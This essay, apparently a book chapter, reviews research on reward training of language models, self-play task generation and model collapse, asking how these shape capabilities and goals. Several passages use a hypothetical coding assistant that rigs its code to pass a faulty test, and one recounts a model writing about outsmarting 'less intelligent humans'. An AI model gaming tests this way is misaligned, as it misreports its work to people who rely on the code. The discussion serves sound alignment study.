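The trained model is almost twice as likely to solve a problem for someone who asks once, but half as likely for someone who can check a thousand answers. Training could make the model lose its ability to solve B because correct answers to B are so rare. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, only about 4% of the groups of attempts at B will contain a correct answer. The model learns nothing about B from the other groups, while training on problems like A keeps changing the weights it needs to solve B.

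### Base models that overtake trained ones

Real models show the same pattern. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Their six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up with tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

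The trained models also solved very few problems that their starting models could not. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Longer training made the loss worse. Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems with GRPO and tested it on 821 others:

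| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution by the base model for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Their standard may have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then makes a second error of 100 that cancels the first. The programming results are better evidence, since guessing hardly ever produces code that passes every test.

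*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, first posted in July 2025) compared the starting and trained versions of models problem by problem, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each problem. It counts a problem as "kept" if both versions solve it at least once, "gained" if only the trained version does, and "lost" if only the starting version does.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
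|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion, mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem about once in k attempts, all k attempts will fail about 37% of the time, so two tests of the same model would differ. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 163 against 36.

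The training still greatly improved success at the first attempt. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded at its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL succeeded 28% of the time with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.

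Imitation had a different effect from reinforcement learning when Wu and colleagues trained one Qwen model each way on the same dataset. On Minerva, the model trained by imitation gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the one trained by reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34. Yue and colleagues also found that a Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every value of k. Unlike a reward, an example can show a model a solution it would never have produced itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found that imitation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but this is compatible with these results because they measured forgetting on unrelated tasks.

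### Training that seems to add abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) developed ProRL to try to get past this limit. They argued that most experiments stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to find new solutions. They trained for much longer, using GRPO with a KL penalty, resets of the reference model and other measures to keep the model exploring. They concluded that prolonged training leads a model to new solutions.

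The counts in *The Invisible Leash* partly confirm this. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model however many attempts the researchers allowed. Of the 48 problems that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but it also lost 113 problems outside mathematics. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, so the unfavourable totals are unlikely to reflect hostility to the method. ProRL's starting model had learned to reason by imitating R1, so some of what it could already do came from another model's reward training rather than from human text.

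Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that both sides are right about different periods of training. A model assigns a score to each possible action, and a higher score means a higher probability. In their simplified version of GRPO, the expected change in the score of an action v is proportional to

π(v) · (r(v) − r̄)

where π(v) is the probability that the model takes the action, r(v) is the action's average reward and r̄ is the average over everything the model does.

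Suppose a model uses a common method half the time and a rare method 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. The common method works on 80% of attempts and the rare one always works. The average reward is 0.41, so training pushes the common method up by 0.5 × 0.39 and the rare one by 0.01 × 0.59, which is 33 times weaker. Once the common method has grown to 99% of attempts and the rare one makes up the rest, the average reward is 0.802. The common method's average reward of 0.8 is now slightly below that, so training starts to move probability to the rare one.

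The rare method has to survive the first stage. The second stage then requires it to earn more reward than the common method, because if both always worked, the rare one would never become as common.

Yao and colleagues demonstrated the two stages in a simulation with three possible actions. They also tested a version of GRPO on language models that learns only from below-average attempts. On AIME 2025, a Qwen model solved 14 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, both before training and after ordinary GRPO, and 20 after the modified training. This is evidence that a better algorithm can avoid the narrowing, but it doesn't show that longer training reverses it. Wu and colleagues tracked a 300-step run in which the losses on an olympiad benchmark grew from 22 problems at step 30 to 61 at the end, while the gains fell from 13 to 5.

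Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for new abilities in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*. They invented four small systems of algebra, which made it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. In one, a model must combine the settings of three rotors by adding letters, so that ACZ and BBC make BDB. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps on single-operation problems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

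As in the earlier example of forty choices, the success rates of the steps multiply. Raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% takes a five-step chain from about 0.24% to about 17%, and the models behaved much as this predicts. Of the chains that the starting models failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those, even though training had never rewarded a chain. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had been good at.

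In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to supply the successes that reward training needs. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They chose 20 of these problems, trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Before training, there were 538 cases across the five models in which a model failed to solve a problem. The procedure turned 226 of these into successes and caused 38 new failures.

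Some of this gain must come from the teacher, and the comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of the rewards. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had learned to reason by imitating R1, yet it solved none of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 5 in 256 attempts. If something in the test settings lowered the models' starting scores, part of the improvement may reflect abilities they already had.

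### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about how many failures count as inability, so the two sides could agree on every success rate and still disagree about whether an ability is new. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model after 128 failures, which rules out only success rates above about 2%. In their illustration, the chain with a 0.24% success rate would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time, so the model could already solve it by the standard of *The Invisible Leash*.

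The choice of task also matters. Pretraining text contains a great deal of competition mathematics but none of Wang's invented algebra, so the model had more left to learn about the algebra. The single-step training also covered exactly the rules that the longer problems required. ProRL's results also suggest that the task matters, since new problems made up 3.6% of version 2's successes outside mathematics but only 0.7% within it.

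Training length explains less than ProRL's developers suggested. Wang's models gained abilities after 100 steps, while the model that Yue and colleagues trained was still losing coverage after 450, and ProRL's much longer training ended with more losses than gains. These experiments used different models, tasks and algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of length. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would take models beyond the base model.

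### Random and wrong rewards

Other experiments cast doubt on how much models learn from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded models at random or for wrong answers, and Qwen models still improved at mathematics, but Llama models did not. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on more kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before training and after training with each kind of reward.

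| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Rewards for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so Qwen must have improved for some other reason. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers properly. A reward for format alone produced nearly half the gain from correct rewards, raising Qwen's MATH500 score to 55.3.

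A separate research team blamed contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining, and there is good evidence that it had. When *Mirage or Method* gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. But random rewards improved both models on the Operation problems, none of which either model could complete this way.

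*Mirage or Method* proposes familiarity, rather than contamination, as the explanation. Its researchers measured this by pass@k before training and found that bad rewards mostly helped where a model could already find the answer within a few attempts. But random rewards also raised Qwen's score on the unfamiliar SynLogic puzzles, and rewards for wrong answers lowered its score on one set of familiar problems. Familiarity still fits the results better than contamination does.

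Random rewards gave Qwen 55% of the improvement that correct rewards did on MATH500, but only 21% on SynLogic, where most of the improvement therefore depended on correct rewards. A rise in accuracy on a familiar task like MATH500 is thus weak evidence that a model learned much from its reward. This also limits what can be concluded from Yue's mathematics results, because most of them come from Qwen models on the kind of task where correct rewards made the least difference.

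### What these tests reveal about goals

All these experiments count correct answers, which a model can give in pursuit of many different goals. Even if every reasoning step of a trained model came from its base model, its motives might have changed. For example, an assistant that aims to pass tests can return 54 for one input with a line of simple code, so it may not need any reasoning step that its base model lacked. Conversely, AlphaZero made a queen retreat that was new to grandmasters while pursuing the familiar goal of winning at chess.

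Pass@k is also a poor guide to how much a change in motives would matter. By this measure, a model that succeeds once in 8,192 attempts already has the ability. If a base model rigged its code once in 8,192 attempts and its trained version did so in most attempts, the same reasoning would imply that training had added nothing, even though the change would matter greatly to anyone who relied on the code.

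Failing to find a behaviour in the base model wouldn't prove that training can't produce it. A long plan in pursuit of an unintended goal could become feasible without any reward for the plan as a whole, as the chains did in Wang's experiment, though the model would still need a motive to carry it out.

The loss of rarely solved problems is a change within one model, so it does not by itself show that reward training narrows the range of goals, which concerns differences between models. The same applies to ProRL, where the model's final answers became more alike even though its choice of each next token became less predictable. Two trained models could each settle on fewer methods and still differ from each other, as separate runs of AlphaZero settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

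The random-reward experiments are more relevant to whether a model stays anchored to human data. On MATH500, Qwen gained 16.7 points when trained with random rewards, while Llama gained only 6.1 with correct ones. What the models had learned before reward training seems to have mattered more than whether the rewards were correct. If the same is true of motives, pretraining would still shape a model's goals after training on outcomes, but training could also strengthen tendencies that nobody chose to reward.

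## Models that set their own training tasks

In the experiments described so far, people chose most of the problems, even where a program or another model graded the answers. Since 2025, several research teams have trained language models on tasks the models make up themselves. This removes another source of human influence and lets a model affect what it practises. Whether the model can also affect its own goals depends on how much of the process people still control.

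### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. A round of training goes like this:

1. The model, acting as proposer, reads six of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input that should differ from them.
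2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The system hides one part of the puzzle. The same model, now acting as solver, must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. The solver makes eight trial attempts, which give an estimate p of how often it succeeds.
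5. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, which Python checks. The proposer earns 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. Wrong or badly formatted answers lose points. Both rewards then change the weights of the one network.

Suppose the model proposes a program meant to calculate Fibonacci numbers, with the input 10. If the program works, the solver has to predict 55. If a bug makes the program return 54, the correct answer is 54, because the solver has to predict the program's actual output. The answer key is therefore almost never wrong, but it contains no information about what people want from code.

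The only example that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the trained models on benchmarks written by people (the scores are average percentages):

| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
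| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model averaged 50.4 across both subjects, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The large gains in mathematics are surprising for a model that practised only on programs. But Qwen models also improve at mathematics when the rewards are random, so part of the gain may have little to do with the puzzles.

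The "zero" in the name refers only to data used after pretraining. Alibaba says it pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Absolute Zero trained on 384 responses in each of 500 steps. Each response was limited to 8,096 tokens, so together they totalled at most about 1.6 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining data. People also wrote the proposer's instructions, in which they asked for something like an IQ test and suggested using trees, graphs and dynamic programming.

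Rewarding the model for the puzzles it set added only modestly to the gain from training it to solve them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model only as a solver, its overall average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training it in both roles raised the average to 46.8.

### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama model wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". While preparing to propose a puzzle, it planned a ludicrously convoluted function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers say they saw several worrying passages from this model and print one of them. They conclude that such systems still need oversight.

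Much of the passage fits the task, since the instructions were to challenge a test subject and the proposer's reward is highest when the solver usually fails. Someone who sets a hard exam might also talk about outsmarting the candidates. The instructions did not mention less intelligent humans, but a model could have learned that language from science fiction.

The passage is therefore very weak evidence that the training gave the model a new goal. Researchers could give the original Llama model the same instructions thousands of times and count similar remarks, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a comparison or how often the trained model made these remarks. Even if the remarks did become more common, a goal of outsmarting people should also affect what the model does in other situations, and in this example the model only wrote a puzzle.

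### Hard puzzles and evenly split answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without the program that checks answers. They start with two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes a mathematics problem, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for wording the problem like others in the same batch. Ignoring that penalty, the two systems reward the same success rates very differently:

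| Measured success rate | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Absolute Zero favours puzzles that the solver usually fails but sometimes solves, while R-Zero favours problems on which about half the answers agree. Chance makes this difference smaller than the table suggests. If a puzzle's true success rate is q, Absolute Zero's proposer receives an average reward of (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, because the reward is zero when all eight attempts fail. This average peaks at 0.65, when q is about 26%. A puzzle with a true success rate of 1 in 8 has an average reward of 0.53, only slightly more than the 0.50 for a puzzle that the solver gets right half the time.

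A success rate of 1 in 8 also means something different in each system. In Absolute Zero, it means Python has confirmed that one of the eight answers is right. In R-Zero, the same rate over eight attempts would mean that no two answers agreed, often because the problem is ambiguous or makes no sense. That is a good reason to exclude such problems, and R-Zero trains its solver only on problems where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

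R-Zero treats its solver's most common answer to a question as the correct label and rewards the solver for matching it. If six of the solver's ten attempts give the wrong answer 54 for the tenth Fibonacci number, training makes 54 more likely. Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points. Over the same rounds, the share of R-Zero's labels that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63%. In the fourth round, the model's average score dropped from 49.1 to 46.5.

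Wrong labels are only part of the explanation. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when another grader still judged 71% of its labels correct, while the larger model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also makes that output less varied and amplifies the model's biases. When they used one network for both roles, its performance peaked after the first round. Absolute Zero also uses one network, but it gets its answers by running Python code.

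### Games and documents

Games also provide a check that doesn't rely on the model grading itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. People, not the model, chose the games, but the opponent becomes harder to beat as the model improves. A Qwen model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% for a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. Self-play on poker alone raised the Qwen model's average to 43.4%.

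In some games one player has an advantage, such as moving first, so SPIRAL compares each result with the average for that role in that game. Without this adjustment, models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 steps. The reward for winning was evidently not enough to maintain the habit of reasoning that the researchers wanted to transfer to other subjects.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead used human text as the source of its tasks. A model wrote questions and answers based on 20,000 documents, then answered the questions without seeing the documents. As in R-Zero, the question-writer's reward peaked when half the attempts succeeded. The average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, and SPICE outperformed R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models tested.

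Performance improved in both roles. Later question-writers reduced a fixed solver's success rate from 55% to 35%, and later solvers raised the success rate on a fixed question-writer's problems from 55% to 85%. The "goals" that Liu and colleagues describe SPICE as generating for itself are tasks, and the model earns its reward for a correct answer whatever the question is about.

### Gains and loss of variety in later systems

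Researchers soon applied the idea to other kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) has a model write its own search questions and reports that the model matches or outperforms strong systems trained on curated questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, writing code to draw the pictures the questions are about.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The practice problems become harder as the agents improve. On problems kept out of training, the solve rate rose from 12.7% to 45.1% over fifteen generations. With a fixed set of practice problems, the better of the two agents tested reached 32.0%. Progress was uneven, and one agent in the ninth generation solved only 11.9%.

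Many systems soon stop finding new kinds of task. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of problems in R-Zero-style training stagnates early, and that standard measures of variety don't detect this. It suggests that this happens because language has no equivalent to the rules of a game like chess, which keep forcing players into new positions that matter. No rule guarantees that a newly worded question is really difficult.

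R-Zero's penalty, for example, compares the wording of problems within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that this misses problems that look different but need the same reasoning, as well as problems repeated from earlier rounds. The penalty still helps, since removing it lowered R-Zero's mathematics score by 3.3 points.

Without outside correction, a model tends to propose tasks to which it already assigns high probability. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that proposers drift towards tidy, familiar tasks that resemble their pretraining data and neglect rarer ones, such as subtle metaphors. Such training can narrow the range of tasks a model practises and keep it close to the most common parts of human text. This counts against the idea that a model setting its own tasks will quickly move away from human data.

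Designers have responded by controlling task selection more closely. *Tool-R0* (2026) samples the subject and number of tools for each task from a user-defined mixture. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) stores the recurring causes of a model's errors and bases new questions on them. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), with three interacting roles, reports improvement over more than 250 steps, compared with 45 for R-Zero's solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) stops training the challenger altogether, which is consistent with the small benefit Absolute Zero got from training its proposer.

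### Deciding what is interesting

Zhao and colleagues place their method in a longer line of research on systems that invent tasks for an agent. A well-known example is POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It created obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker by altering earlier courses. It kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gave priority to those that differed most from earlier ones.

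Human judgement shapes how POET measures novelty, because its designers chose which differences between environments would count, such as the roughness of the ground and the width of the gaps. Any other difference added nothing to novelty, however much it might have mattered to a walker.

Some tasks are new and learnable but pointless, such as endless small variations on fetching an object. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, therefore uses a language model to identify which tasks are interesting. The language model learned from human text what people find interesting, so the system depends on human data even if nobody chooses the individual tasks.

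Absolute Zero does not explicitly reward the model for proposing interesting tasks. Zhao and colleagues tried adding rewards for unusual code and for surprising answers, but found no significant difference in performance. The proposer's programs became more varied and complex without these rewards. But the instructions asked for creativity and difficulty, so people had already told the model what kind of novelty they wanted.

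### Tasks, selection rules and standards of success

A system could choose its tasks, the rule that picks tasks, or the standard that decides whether an attempt succeeds. Current systems mostly choose only the tasks:

| System | Who chooses the tasks | Rule for picking tasks | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model | The solver fails often but not always | Python's result |
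| R-Zero | The model | About half the solver's answers agree | The solver's most common answer |
| SPIRAL | People choose the games | The opponent is the current model | The rules of the game |
| SPICE | The model, using documents | Half the attempts succeed | The answer taken from the document |

People wrote everything in the last two columns. R-Zero is a partial exception, because people chose majority voting as the standard but the model supplies the votes. *J-Zero* (2026) goes further and lets a judge evolve along with the challenger and the solver. The selection rule can also include a separate test for admitting tasks to training, which *Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes from the proposer's reward.

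The choice of training tasks can already affect a model's goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin during training mostly corrected the agents' unintended goal. If a model chose its own rule for selecting tasks and kept to familiar ones, it might never train on a case where the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour. This could happen even if the model had no wish to protect the unintended goal.

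Letting a model choose the standard of success would be a larger change. If its reward depended only on meeting its own standard, it could get the most reward by choosing one that every answer meets, and a model learns nothing from GRPO when every answer succeeds. To avoid this, designers would have to add a rule for judging standards, so people would still control the process, though less directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest a step toward letting models choose the standard, in which a model learns how to turn its proposals into problems with answers.

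A standard based on the model's own judgement could also exaggerate small differences between models. Suppose a coding assistant reports a faulty test in 60% of its attempts and rigs its code to pass the test in the other 40%. If the most common response counts as correct, as in R-Zero, training will tend to make it report the fault every time. An assistant that starts with the opposite percentages will tend to end up always rigging its code. Behaviour would then vary more across models, and perhaps goals would too. If every base model started out favouring the same response, the same procedure would make them all more alike.

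None of these experiments tested this with motives, but R-Zero shows how a standard of this kind can deteriorate. GPT-4o could check R-Zero's labels because the problems were mathematical, but to check a motive such as honesty, researchers would need a reference that the model's own training had not changed.

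## Training on model-written data

R-Zero's model improved for three rounds while it learned from its own answers, and then it got worse. A slower version of this loop runs across the industry, because people publish model-written text and developers train later models on it, deliberately or by accident. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls the gradual loss of information about the original human data "model collapse". If models learn more from each other and less from people, their goals might also drift away from human ones, even without any reward in training.

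### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose people's answers to some question are numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A simple model of these answers needs only two numbers, a mean and a variance. We train it by drawing 100 answers at random and calculating their mean and variance. The model then generates 100 new answers, and we fit the next model only to those.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance (the value that makes the data most probable) is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n answers, its expected value is (n − 1)/n of the true variance. For n = 100 that is a fall of 1% per round, so

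expected variance after k rounds = 0.99^k

After 100 rounds, the average is about 37% of the original. A typical run is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that stay wide pull up the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays at 1. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* why every run still eventually shrinks towards zero. Chance raises or lowers the variance by a percentage each time, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays at 1 because, at any given point, a few runs are extremely wide.

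Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre stays in place, the share of answers more than one original standard deviation from the centre falls from 32% to 10%, and the share more than three away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. Rare words are also lost first. Under a formula derived by Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurs 10 times in the original text has about an 18% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive.

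The centre also drifts. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, its expected squared distance from the starting point after 100 rounds is 0.63, and the remaining variance is 0.37. These two quantities add up to 1 after any number of rounds. So as each model's answers become less varied, separate runs drift apart, and the pooled output of all the runs varies exactly as much as the human answers did.

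The same thing happens with two behaviours. Suppose a coding assistant reports a faulty test in 90% of its attempts and rigs its code in the other 10%, and each successor learns from a random sample of its predecessor's attempts. Every line of successors will eventually do only one or the other. Shumailov and colleagues show that a behaviour's chance of becoming the only one equals its original share, so out of 100 lines, about 90 would always report the fault and about 10 would always rig the code. The models now differ more from one another, but they all still behave in ways the first assistant sometimes did.

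### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation of the model on the continuations. They print examples of the output up to generation 9.

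The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Generations trained without any of the real articles did 20 to 28 points worse, according to the paper. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance got only slightly worse. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the two results are not perfectly comparable.

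Given one prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. By generation 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers penalised repetition, the perplexity roughly doubled.

Later generations mostly wrote text that the first model would have given a high probability, as expected from the bell curve. The generation method probably contributed, since it searched for likely continuations instead of sampling at random. But later generations also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. A neural network makes errors in fitting its data, and its successors learn those errors, so collapse can add new kinds of text as well as remove rare ones. In this experiment the new text was nonsense about jackrabbits, and nothing suggests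 that such errors would give a model a goal.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation throws away the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. When this replaced the old data, errors on the original stories increased with every generation. When it was added to the old data, they stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models.)

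A linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows why. Each round's new data contains fresh random noise. If new data replaces old, the noise from every round adds up in full, and after n rounds the error is n times that of the first. If data accumulates, round i contributes only 1/i of the training data, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each model trains only on newly generated data, but on more of it each round, round i adds 1/i.

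| Rounds | Data replaced | Data replaced by a growing amount | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are errors relative to the first round. The error stays bounded only when data accumulates, so keeping the original data matters as well as the amount of data.

Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in models that generated pictures of faces. The pictures continued to show both men and women, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

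Developers' practice is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. On these grounds, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the best-known predictions of collapse rest on unrealistic experiments, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Schaeffer also co-led the accumulation experiments, so this is not an independent assessment. Less is known about models that learn from one another. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research covers the long-term effects.

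Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even in mixtures of real and synthetic data. Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means, since Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it was closer to avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising.

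Losing rare cases matters more for a model's goals than the average error does. A motive that a base model acts on once in 10,000 attempts could vanish without visibly changing the model's perplexity. That motive might be a willingness to cheat or to refuse an order that nearly everyone else would follow.

### What a filter changes

The experiments above trained each model on everything its predecessor wrote, but developers usually select which outputs to train on. DeepSeek, for example, kept only correct reasoning samples for R1. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse the effect of selection over many rounds in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their example, an image generator offers four pictures, the user picks one, and only the chosen pictures enter the next training set.

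They assume that a person picks output x from a group with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much people like it. If the group is very large and each new model fits its data perfectly, then

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z

where p_t(x) is the probability that the model writes x after t rounds and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, the original probability has been multiplied by exp(t · r(x)), apart from the constant. This is the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection have the same effect as reward training with β = 0.1. In the earlier example, a model that rigged its code once in 10,000 attempts would again end up doing so in 69% of them, although every round consisted of ordinary imitation.

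Smaller groups slow this down. With four outputs to choose from, a rare favourite with a reward of 1, when the others have 0, becomes about 1.9 times as common in the first round, compared with 2.7 times for a very large group. The end result is the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with no fresh human data, only the best-liked outputs eventually remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

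A filter gives the drift a direction. Without one, about 90 of the 100 lines of coding assistants ended up reporting the faulty test. If the filter is the faulty test itself, all 100 will end up rigging their code. If the filter is a reviewer who prefers honest reports, all 100 will end up reporting the fault. Lines that share a filter therefore become more alike, though using different filters can make them diverge.

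Human data limits how far this goes. Suppose each training set mixes filtered outputs with original data in which 1 attempt in 10,000 is rigged, and people's choices again follow the formula, with a reward of 1 for rigged code. Repeating the calculation until it settles gives:

| Share of filtered outputs in the data | Final share of rigged code |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 75% | 60% |
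| 100% | 100% |

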